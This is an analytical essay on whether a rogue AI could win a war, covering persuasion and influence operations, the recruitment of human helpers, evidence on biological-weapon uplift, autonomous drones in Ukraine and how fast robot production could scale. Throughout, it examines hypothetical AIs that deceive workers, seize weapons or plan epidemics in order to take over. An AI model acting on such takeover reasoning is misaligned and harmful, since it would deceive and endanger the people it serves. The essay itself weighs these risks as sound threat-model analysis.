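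OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an August case in which accounts in Russia promoted a supposed expert community called the International Burke Institute. OpenAI sampled 36 articles from the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of other people's work. Few people saw the posts, and OpenAI placed the campaign at the low end of Category Three.

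In October 2026 OpenAI exposed the first Category Five operation it had found since it began publishing reports on such campaigns. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, Russian operators ran a research centre in Latin America that published material damaging to Ukraine, and politicians in several countries probably commented publicly on the campaign's output. OpenAI says the operation contributed to a public dispute between Ukraine and Poland, according to Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*, but the operators used AI mainly to write internal reports. Those reports warrant some scepticism because the operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could claim credit for, and their measures of success looked inflated, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI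 powered fake news campaigns*.

The most successful of these operations relied on a plausible institution and real staff, with AI in a supporting role. The ratings also measure how far material spread, not how many people believed it. And developers can only report the operations they catch, so a more capable campaign run on a private model might not appear in their reports.

### From changed opinions to a won war

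To win a war by persuasion alone, an attacker would have to convince a government to surrender or its soldiers to stop fighting. Participants in the experiments had agreed to take part and were paid. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves doubted in 2025 that people would keep up demanding political conversations outside a survey. People in a country under attack have even less time for such conversations, and their government can restrict the platforms that would host them.

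However, an AI that people already use doesn't have to compete for their attention. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics. Whoever controls a popular assistant could reach far more than 5 per cent of a population. On the rogue route, the AI itself would be in control. Outsiders can try to influence the assistants too. Schroeder and colleagues point to a pro-Kremlin network called "Pravda", which duplicates articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit, apparently to get them into the training data of AI models.

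A defender can use the same tools. If both sides send equally good persuaders to the same people, much of the effect should cancel out, and the defending government has the advantage of being familiar to a public that is already angry at the attacker. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that friendly swarms could fully offset hostile ones, because outrage spreads better than nuance and honest campaigners won't impersonate people. A government fighting for survival may be more willing to do so. The imbalance would be more serious if both sides depended on the same supplier. Hackenburg and colleagues observe that a company could then favor one side by deciding which positions its models will argue for. An AI with its own goals could do the same.

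People under attack also grow suspicious, which could make them harder to persuade. There is some evidence against relying on this, since experiments have not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. But those experiments did not test labelling messages as written by the enemy, which is a much stronger warning. An attacker might even welcome suspicion. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may be happy to see their fakes exposed, because exposure also spreads confusion. A public that trusts nothing might ignore an evacuation order or a health warning, which would help an attacker who was also using other weapons, but it would be just as likely to ignore the attacker's offer of peace terms.

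For these reasons, mass persuasion seems able to tip a close vote or slow a country's response, but unlikely to defeat a determined opponent by itself.

### A few people in the right places

A natural reply is that an attacker doesn't need to influence the public, only an officer who will pass on a false report or an engineer who will open a door. Their attention is much easier to get than the public's, because people read messages that seem to come from a friend or a superior.

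Operators have already tried to influence people with AI. Anthropic found a network with links to an Iranian opposition group that had Claude read roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI. Because they already trusted the activist, the AI did not have to spend months earning their trust. The network also compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a gentler approach, in which invented American and Chinese immigrant personas encouraged an influencer who was already criticising the United States.

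Coercion has relied on people as well as software. *OpenAI uncovers global Chinese intimidation operation through one official's use of ChatGPT* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes a campaign against Chinese dissidents abroad. Its operators posed as US immigration officials, forged court documents and spread a false report that one dissident had died. The campaign appeared to involve hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The official whose ChatGPT use exposed it mostly used the tool to keep records, and ChatGPT refused a request to plan how to discredit Japan's incoming prime minister. AI could take over much of the campaign's work, but the case doesn't show that it has.

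Averages across many people don't show how hard it is to deceive one particular person. An attacker who needs to deceive a specific general cannot switch to another if the attempt fails, and the general can phone someone to check. The danger is greatest when the target has no time to check, as might happen to leaders in a nuclear crisis.

Recruitment is easier because the attacker can approach anyone. If an AI approaches 100,000 people and one in 10,000 agrees to help, it gains ten helpers, even though its average effect is almost zero. But if one in a hundred reports the approach, a thousand reports could expose the operation, and a larger network is even harder to keep secret.

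In the closest real case that Anthropic describes, a Chinese government-aligned operator who spoke no Arabic tried to recruit people in Syria to inform on Uyghur units in the country's new army. The operator looked for people under financial stress and offered them payment. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect, translated incoming replies and played an Arabic-speaking expert who checked the approach for mistakes. The case shows that AI can remove the language barrier to recruiting agents, but it is much weaker evidence about how many people agree to inform, and a human still chose the mission.

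People may not know whom they are helping. The Latin American employees of the Russian research centre interviewed experts and wrote reports in good faith, as far as OpenAI could tell. In Clymer's story, U3's biotechnology companies deceive their staff in the same way. An AI with money and a convincing company behind it might hire people for ordinary tasks without persuading them of anything. But a technician who will assemble a machine without asking why may stop when the instructions start to look criminal. None of the persuasion experiments asked anyone to take a serious risk or break the law, and persuading people to give away part of a £1 bonus doesn't show that they could be persuaded to commit treason.

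How much ten helpers could do for a rogue AI depends on what they have access to. They could keep its computers running or let it into a laboratory, but they could not occupy a country. The AI would still need a weapon or a machine to do most of the damage, unless the people it won over already commanded the army, as in *AI 2027*.

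## Could AI systems plan and carry out a biological attack?

Disease suits an attacker with few helpers because an epidemic spreads on its own once it starts. Disease causes many of the deaths in three of the four published stories about a rogue AI. As of October 2026, however, there was no public evidence that an AI agent had started a biological weapons project on its own, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*.

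Successful biological attacks by people are also extremely rare. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, this is because most people don't want to commit terrorism, and the few who do rarely have the expertise or resources for a biological weapon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that AI will supply the expertise. Whether AI can do so depends on which parts of the work hold people back.

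### What stands in an attacker's way

Published assessments divide the work in slightly different ways, but four stages cover most of it.

| Stage | What it involves | Main obstacles | How much AI helped by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Understanding the biology and making a plan | Information | A great deal |
| Design | Choosing or altering an organism | Information and specialist judgement | Increasingly, for work done on a computer |
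| Production | Turning the plan into a living organism | Hands-on skill, equipment, and detection while preparing | Little in the one large trial, which used 2025 models |
| Delivery | Exposing people to the organism | Equipment, engineering skill and detection | Little public evidence either way |

AI has advanced furthest at the first stage. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has a 322-question test on troubleshooting virology experiments. Leading experts averaged 22 per cent on portions of it, while the latest models scored between 55 and 61 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Novices who used AI scored only 28 per cent. They may have used older models, which would explain some of the gap, but it also suggests that novices don't get the best answers a model can give.

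The later stages depend on tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing the work and find hard to write down. Abi Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that AI's help with planning changes the overall odds very little because every later step must also succeed. If seven steps each have a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing all seven is less than 1 per cent. If AI raised three of those steps to 90 per cent, the total would rise to about 4.6 per cent, almost six times as high but still low.

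In this calculation, the attacker gets only one try at each step. With two independent tries at each of the original seven steps, the overall chance of success would be 13 per cent. But laboratory failures are often not independent, because someone who lacks a skill tends to fail again for the same reason.

Attackers also have to avoid detection. In 2025 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, held an exercise on AI and biology. Participants discussed past attempts by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and by al-Qaeda, and concluded that these and other groups had failed mainly because they lacked scientific expertise or because the authorities stopped them first (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025, *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*). Better advice from a chatbot helps with the lack of expertise but does much less to help a group avoid being caught.

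### The trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on hands-on work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone, with no instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using AI, and could attempt each task as often as they liked.

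Three core tasks together modelled the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Access to AI evidently didn't turn novices into competent virologists, even though one of the models available, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, as METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, points out.

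With so few successes, the main result is very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. The researchers had chosen the number of participants on the assumption that 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group would succeed. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result.

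The finer measurements favour AI slightly. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55 per cent of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, with more people reaching each one. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6, so AI might slightly reduce the chance of success, but a tenfold improvement is very unlikely.

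Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The trial could overstate or understate what novices can do with AI. Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory, so participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a lab, and they tested the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. A real novice would therefore face a harder job. But 40 per cent of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work, and better-trained users might have got more from the AI. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effect.

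### What newer models might change

The models in that trial were more than a year old by November 2026, when *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) analysed the participants' conversations with AI. It found that the 2025 models had often given incorrect advice, and that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If wrong answers caused part of the failure, better models should remove part of it, even though many people had read the trial as proof that the need for tacit knowledge would protect the world however good the models became.

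But the new analysis didn't test people in a laboratory again, so it is unknown how much the improvement would raise the success rate. People may still carry out correct advice badly, and novices can't correct mistakes they don't recognise.

Studies of computer-based tasks show a much larger effect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes a study of eight sets of such tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The review also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, results from beginners would be a poor guide to how much AI helps the most dangerous users. A group that already includes a biologist may need help with only a few steps, and the large trial did not test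 anyone with that background.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer but much smaller trial. Novices had five hours to write a plan with help from either Reflection's own model, Beam, or a rival, Kimi K3. The trial involved no laboratory work and covered only one pathogen, and its results were not statistically significant. Reflection was in the early stages of laboratory trials in November 2026. No finished laboratory trial with 2026 models had been found by then, so the hands-on evidence still comes from systems that developers have since replaced several times.

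### The developers' thresholds

AI companies can't wait for such trials before each release, so they set thresholds in advance and judge whether a new model has reached them. Anthropic uses two for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known kinds and CB-2 for novel ones. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain weapons with catastrophic potential and then use them, according to the notes in *CB Threat Models*.

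In July 2026 Anthropic said that it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It later treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities too, and released it with the same protections against misuse. By treating the models this way, Anthropic commits itself to precautions without claiming that anyone has watched a novice build a weapon with Claude's help, so its position is compatible with the weak result of the 2025 trial.

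A model judged to be below Anthropic's CB-2 threshold could still be very useful to a capable team. Anthropic used to define the threshold by whether a model could assist moderately resourced teams backed by experts. In 2026 it changed the test to whether a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the newer wording appears harder to satisfy. In June the company judged Claude Mythos 5 to be below CB-2 but said that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also described that judgement as much less clear than for earlier models.

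Outsiders can't easily check these decisions. MCNAIR independently reviewed the finding that the later Claude Mythos 5.1 was also below CB-2, and pointed out that it depended heavily on labor-intensive evaluations. The most recent automated CB-2 test that the reviewers knew of dated from May.

CB-1 roughly matches the small-group route to an AI-run war. A rogue AI would need something closer to CB-2 if it wanted a disease that existing medicine could not handle, as the AIs in the published scenarios do. Neither threshold measures whether an AI could do the physical work without people.

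### Viruses that AI has designed

The most striking result at the design stage comes from King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*. They used AI to write complete genomes, the full genetic instructions for an organism, and some of the genomes worked. Press accounts date the result differently because the team posted a first version on 17 September 2025 and the journal *Science* published the article on 6 August 2026. Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* covered the first version at the time, while Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* dates the achievement to August.

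The viruses are bacteriophages, which infect bacteria, not people. The researchers modelled them on a phage with only 11 genes, whose genome other scientists had sequenced in 1977 and built from scratch in 2003. Its genes overlap, so a single change can affect several proteins, which makes even this small genome hard to redesign. Arc Institute's *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* (2025), the designers' own account, says 16 of the 285 designs they tested worked. All 16 infected two related strains of the bacterium *E. coli* but did not grow on six others. The strain the team used in its experiments is harmless.

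Each working genome the AI designed differed from its nearest natural relative by 67 to 392 mutations. One used a protein from a distantly related phage, a substitution that human engineers had tried and failed to make.

People still did much of the work. They chose the template, gave the models extra training on related phages, wrote software that could recognise the overlapping genes, adjusted the prompts and filtered thousands of candidates. They then built and tested the designs in a laboratory, because only experiments could show which ones were viable. *From prompts to genomes* notes more generally that a genome can match the patterns a model has learned without being feasible as an organism.

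A virus that could cause a human epidemic would have to get into human cells, withstand the immune system and pass from person to person. The phage experiments tested none of this. Arc Institute says its models cannot write the genomes of human viruses because the developers deliberately left those genomes out of the training data. This is a safeguard, so it doesn't show what the technique could do with that data. The experiments show that AI can design a small working virus when skilled people supply a good template and a quick, safe way to test the results. An attacker would have no comparable way to test hundreds of designs for a virus that causes human disease.

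### The 60 million deaths in the NTI exercise

The NTI exercise took place at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, with 14 senior figures from government, industry and research. In its scenario, an extremist group in a fictional country uses AI design tools to engineer a virus, then releases it. By August 2027, the resulting pandemic has caused more than 850 million cases and 60 million deaths.

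The scenario's death toll follows from numbers the organisers chose, which Severance and colleagues list in an appendix. Everyone on Earth is susceptible, one case in ten becomes severe enough to kill without a ventilator, and no vaccine exists until day 400. The organisers took some inputs, such as how fast the virus spreads, from natural outbreaks, but they invented the severity, which is some 200 to 400 times the rate for a related natural disease. If only one case in a hundred were severe, the same 857 million infections could kill at most about 8.6 million people. The model shows what such a virus would do but includes no estimate of whether anybody could make one.

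The scenario also assumes that the hardest stages succeed. Its extremists are wealthy and include trained microbiologists and virologists, so AI improves the work of experts instead of replacing them. The players entered after the outbreak had begun, so they never had to produce the virus or stop the group from producing it.

The experienced people who took part in the exercise judged the scenario plausible, though several placed it among events that security professionals assume to be improbable but worry about anyway. No participant favoured waiting to see what happened. They disagreed about how much AI changes. Some thought advances in AI and automated laboratories would soon allow less sophisticated groups to carry out such an attack, while others said that a lack of access to equipment and tacit knowledge would still stop them. One participant argued that states need AI less because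 they are not limited by a lack of expertise. Another expected AI to help terrorists mainly with attack and states mainly with defence, for example by speeding up vaccine development.

### A weapon its user cannot catch

Human armies have good reasons to avoid using contagious disease as a weapon. An epidemic can spread to the side that started it, to its allies and to the people whose land it hopes to hold, and nobody can recall the disease once it is released. Its effects are also hard to measure. According to Transformer, a British commander plotted to infect Native Americans in 1763, and historians still can't say how many of that year's deaths in Ohio Country resulted from his plan rather than other outbreaks.

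The threat model's distinctive claim is that a rogue AI would lack the main restraint on using disease as a weapon, because it cannot fall ill. This is correct, but only if the AI is acting for itself. If a state carries out the attack, its own soldiers and citizens can still catch the disease, even if an AI planned the attack. Protecting them beforehand would mean vaccinating the whole country without arousing suspicion.

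Some people lack this restraint too. The extremists in the NTI scenario have apocalyptic aims and expect to survive in an isolated compound with its own supplies. A rogue AI would be unusual mainly if it combined their indifference to the consequences with abilities no such group has had.

An AI cannot catch a disease, but an epidemic could still harm it by keeping the people it depends on away from work. Suppose an AI runs in a data centre whose power station needs 100 trained operators. If 20 are ill, 30 are caring for relatives and 20 are afraid to come in, the station has 30 left. The AI may lose its electricity even though hardly any of the operators have died. It also depends on people to repair its cooling systems, deliver spare parts and make its chips, and they could be absent for the same reasons.

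Each scenario with an epidemic addresses this problem in a way that creates another difficulty. The AI in *AI 2027* waits until robots have replaced human workers, which gives people years in which they might discover its intentions. Sable, in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, picks a disease that weakens society without stopping the power stations. That requires much more control than simple destruction, and Sable cannot rehearse a pandemic. Clymer's U3 protects its recruits, so it has to develop and produce a working defence as well as the weapon, both in secret. All three AIs must also deal with survivors who know they are under attack.

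The AI also needs people before the attack. The computer scientist Eric Xing has objected to such scenarios because biological work fails easily. Thomas Larsen, who worked on *AI 2027*, replies that an AI could trick people into doing the work. His reply does address the AI's inability to do physical work itself. Scientists might not know whom they were working for, like the staff of the Russian-run research centre.

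Larsen's reply is less convincing on how an AI would deal with failed experiments. In the 2025 trial, 73 of the 77 people with AI didn't complete the core tasks, even though they wanted to succeed, knew what they were trying to make and could consult the models openly. An AI could do better by deceiving professionals, who have the skills that novices lack. But professionals would struggle to work out why an experiment had failed if they had been misled about what a successful result would look like. Telling them more would help them find the problem, but it would also make them more likely to realise what they are making. A very capable AI might get around this, perhaps by diagnosing the failures itself from the data they send back, but no experiment has tested whether current systems could.

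Automated laboratories might eventually remove the need to trick anyone. OpenAI's GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making one protein by 40 per cent, according to Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist*. This shows that an AI can improve a process by trial and error when the equipment is already in place and each attempt is cheap. Making a protein is far simpler than making a weapon, and the owners of such a laboratory can see what it is doing. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes a middle stage, in which AI agents do some design work alone and direct the experiments, but people still perform them.

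A rogue AI's immunity to disease would help it most once it no longer needed people, which would require machines able to run laboratories, power stations and factories. Until then, an epidemic would threaten the workers who keep the AI running. An AI that controlled that many machines would also have other ways to attack.

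## Could AI systems fight and supply a physical war?

The war in Ukraine is the best evidence of how much of the fighting machines can do. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said that by September 2026 drones accounted for more than 95 per cent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Human pilots flew most of those drones or programmed their routes in advance, so the figure is little evidence of machines making decisions without people.

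An AI-run force would have to sense its surroundings, choose targets, strike them, move, repair its machines and resupply them. By October 2026, machines were doing much of the sensing and the final approach to targets, but very little of the repair.

### The last 500 metres

Much of the routine sensing no longer needs a person watching a screen. In Ukraine, a network of microphones called Zvook recognises drones by their sound from up to 4.8 kilometres away and puts them on a shared map within 12 seconds. Software on drones can recognise tanks, vehicles and soldiers from about a kilometre away in combat, up from 300 metres. These figures come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, as reported in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026). Some claims about Ukrainian sensing systems come only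 from their makers. People still have to work out what the sightings mean. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman points out in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) that the software compares camera images with stored examples and does not understand the situation as an operator does.

Striking targets has changed fastest. A pilot normally flies a small attack drone by radio, and jamming is often the reason it misses. With "last-mile" guidance, the pilot picks the target and software steers the drone over the final stretch, even if the radio link fails. According to CSIS, this raises the hit rate from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent, so one or two drones can do what would otherwise take eight or nine. Short-range drones got the technology on a large scale in 2025. Drones that attack supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front followed in 2026,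 as Axe (2026) describes in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*.

In September 2026 Ukraine tested drone guidance systems from seven companies. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six companies managed this in at least two of three attempts. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* reports that successful AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since January, though a person still made the decision to strike. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, and most of the autonomy on this battlefield works on roughly that timescale.

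Air defence is similar. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* describes an interceptor that automates 95 per cent of the process of shooting down an attack drone, from launch to impact. An operator chooses the target from a live display and gives the order.

### Choosing what to attack

An AI with autonomy over a whole mission would also decide where to go, what counts as a target and when to turn back. The best-documented step in that direction is a small Russian drone that killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when it crashed into a wall and exploded on its way to a petrol station. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that investigators found no antennas in the wreckage of this and similar drones. Each carried a small commercial Nvidia computer, and investigators could read the terrain images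 it navigated by and the kinds of object it was trained to attack, such as propane tanks. People had sent the drone to that petrol station, and its software then selected the exact target.

In *Lethal algorithms*, the weapons specialist Amy McAuliffe calls this partial autonomy, because people picked the general area. She thinks another Russian drone, the V2U, went further. Russia fielded it in early 2025, and it can select and attack targets after launch. Versions from late 2025 had no communications hardware. But somebody still decides where to launch a V2U and what its software should look for.

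Ukraine may have done the same earlier. A Ukrainian drone developer claims that in about mid-2024, near the town of Chasiv Yar, ten drones cut their radio links, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them with no human involved in the final decision. The government has not confirmed this, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). McAuliffe mentions what seems to be the same episode and reports doubts about whether the drones selected their own targets or followed a program. The journal's article also refers to AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war. Under current American practice, AI can help find and rank targets, but a person authorises the attack.

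None of this was yet the normal way to fight. Despite its headline, Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (2026) reports that in July 2026 both sides were at an early stage of testing autonomous target selection in combat. McAuliffe says that there are no reliable counts, but that drones with any AI guidance seem to be a small percentage of the millions used so far.

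Errors are also a bigger risk on longer missions. One expert told UNN that a drone flying 200 kilometres without an operator could develop a fault on the way and threaten its own side. He expects operators to remain for the short and medium term. An army can accept some stray drones if each costs a few hundred dollars, but the same error rate would be much harder to accept in a system that directed thousands of them.

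### Supply and repair

Ukraine's ground robots mainly carry ammunition, food and water to the most dangerous positions and bring the wounded back. They completed 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and more than 25,000 in August, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026). The ministry planned to contract 25,000 more robots in the first half of the year and wants robots to eventually do all frontline logistics, according to Military Times' *Ukraine to field 25,000 ground robots in push to replace soldiers* (2026).

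"Unmanned" is a misleading word for most of this fighting, because people still operate the machines from further back. In April 2026 President Zelenskyy announced that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without any infantry. The Decoder compares this with a similar operation in December 2024, in which soldiers steered every ground robot by remote control. Autonomy on the ground was still experimental when CSIS studied it. Few of the robots fight, and the manufacturer Tencore said in July that only "a very small number" of its machines had combat roles, according to Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in "small numbers" in combat roles*.

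One robot with a machine gun reportedly held a position for about 45 days, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*. That is impressive for a machine that costs less than many cars. But a Ukrainian army spokesperson told Small Wars Journal that there is never enough battery life or ammunition, so someone presumably had to keep resupplying the robot with power and ammunition.

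Repair is the biggest gap. Public accounts of the war describe robots that carry, evacuate and shoot, but as of October 2026 none described machines that repair other machines at the front. The Lowy Institute mentions a Ukrainian unit whose robot made 18 trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move, about an eighth of the month. The rest went on some mix of charging, loading, waiting and maintenance, and people did most of that work.

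### How an AI could come to command weapons

A government could give an AI its weapons, the AI could take over weapons that already exist, or it could build its own.

If a government gives an AI command, the main obstacle is political, since leaders have to agree to it. There is also a technical problem, because the drones that need human pilots least are the hardest for a central AI to direct. A V2U with no antenna cannot receive orders from a pilot or an AI commander. The commander would have to settle everything before launch, or keep a radio link open and accept that it may be jammed. The software on such drones is also not built to plan strategy. According to CSIS, Ukrainian companies deliberately train small, specialised models that run on cheap chips. A general who approves 10,000 of these drones still commands the war and delegates only a narrow decision to each one.

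An AI could avoid having to build factories by taking over existing weapons, either through their networks or by deceiving their operators. How well this worked would depend on the weapon. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) note in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that the United States formally began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. They worry that an AI could find weaknesses much faster than anyone could fix them. That danger is real, but a submarine also has a crew, and an AI that used a weakness to disable it would not gain the use of it. Newer weapons may be easier to capture, because a software update can change the behaviour of many at once, and an AI that controlled the update might control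 the weapons.

Captured weapons also run out. Ukraine's forces used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. At that rate, an AI that seized two million drones would use them up within ten months, and someone would have to charge, arm and launch each one.

An AI that built its own weapons would not need the government's consent or be limited to a captured stockpile. But this is the slowest route and the one most likely to attract attention, because it requires a whole industry.

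### The physical base

Small drones need little of the power, chips, factories and maintenance that make up a physical base. In 2022 seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year. In 2025 more than 500 companies made 4.5 million small piloted drones, many of them in workshops with no traditional production line. The Australian Army Research Centre says output could double in 2026 with enough foreign money, but it also gives 20 million as a possible total, more than four times the 2025 figure. Ukraine's real capacity is therefore uncertain.

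A force that has to maintain itself also needs other kinds of robot. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated how fast robot production could grow (*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière, 2026). In their scenario, robots become able to do most manual work and demand surges at the end of 2027.

| Type of robot | World output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 | Yearly rate clearly achievable by end of 2030 | Higher rate they find plausible |
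|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | About 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged | About 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drone | About 16 million | 33 months | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

Denain and Rivière distrust the trend in humanoid robot output, which would reach about 64,000 in 2026 if it kept doubling every six months. The trend starts from a tiny number, and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity because today's humanoids can do little useful work.

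The scarcest part is the reducer, a precision gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, including six planetary reducers in Denain and Rivière's design. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year, enough for about 500,000 humanoids if they were used for nothing else. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot, which would cut the limit to around 170,000. Robots might need such hands to repair a worn machine, though not to carry boxes. Production can expand, since reducers don't need the clean rooms that chips do, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold by 2030.

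A new factory also takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and usually two years or more in the West. Making ten million humanoid robots a year would require roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas, with about 40,000 people to build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. A rogue AI building on this scale would therefore need 80,000 to 160,000 human workers to get started, though it could hide its purpose from them more easily than it could hide the factories.

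These numbers make the robot economy in *AI 2027* look very fast. In the scenario, factories are producing a million robots a month by the end of 2028, or 12 million a year. On Denain and Rivière's schedule, much of 2028 would be spent building capacity, and making more than 15 million humanoids a year would require unusual luck even at the end of 2030. The comparison is not quite fair, because the scenario's robots need not all be humanoids, and because Denain and Rivière assume human managers throughout and leave out robots that build other robots.

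A country at war can get foreign chips despite restrictions, provided that the rest of the world is still making and trading them. The Nvidia computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone costs a few hundred dollars, and Kramer reports that resellers sell it in Russia although Nvidia doesn't. An AI at war with everyone could not count on that trade. It would also need far more advanced chips for its own data centres, and Nvidia alone makes most of the chips behind the leading systems.

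The AI's factories would compete with its data centres for electricity. Even Damon Binder, one of the most optimistic writers on how fast an automated economy could grow, expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time (*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, 2026). Power stations are also hard to hide or move, which makes them obvious targets.

### Robots that build robots

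Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that a shortage of workers keeps industrial growth slow. If a country doubled its number of factories today, it would have nobody to staff the new ones. Countries therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment. If AI could do all the thinking human work requires, it could also operate machines, and factories could then build robots to serve as their workforce. Their output could go into more factories and robots, and growth would compound.

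To estimate the speed, Binder used US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He applied the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything. It could double about every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction delays. A tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips hardly changes the result, because they make up a small share of total output. If half the output went to people instead, the doubling time would be 20 months.

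The difference between one year and two matters enormously. A fleet of 100,000 robots that doubles every year reaches about 100 million in ten years, because ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. If it doubles every two years, it goes through only five doublings and reaches about 3 million. (Either way it has a head start, since 100,000 is six times the number of humanoids the world built in 2025.)

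The doubling time of a robot fleet depends on how much work it takes to make each robot and its share of the mines, factories and power stations behind it. It also depends on how much of the output goes into growth, how long new factories take to build and how long each robot lasts. War affects all of these. Suppose a fleet starts with 100,000 robots, each robot adds 1.2 new ones a year and a fifth of the robots break down each year. The net gain is 100 per cent, so the fleet doubles every year. If enemy fire raises yearly losses to four-fifths, the net gain falls to 40 per cent and the doubling time rises to about two years. After ten years there are about 3 million robots instead of 100 million, even if each robot is as productive as before and the enemy never hits the factories.

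Binder answers most of the usual objections, with varying success.

Mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so he argues that even large increases in mining costs would do little to slow growth. This argument addresses the price of minerals better than the time it takes to open a mine, since an average construction delay can include a few very slow projects without showing them.

He concedes that machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal parts, are in short supply. Building robots requires them, and so does making reducers. In his model, the shortage is part of a slow start in which total output takes several years to double because the automated sector begins so small, but robot production still rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

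Binder expects cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown severalfold. Coal and gas could last much longer. An economy that relied on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants instead would take closer to two years than one to double.

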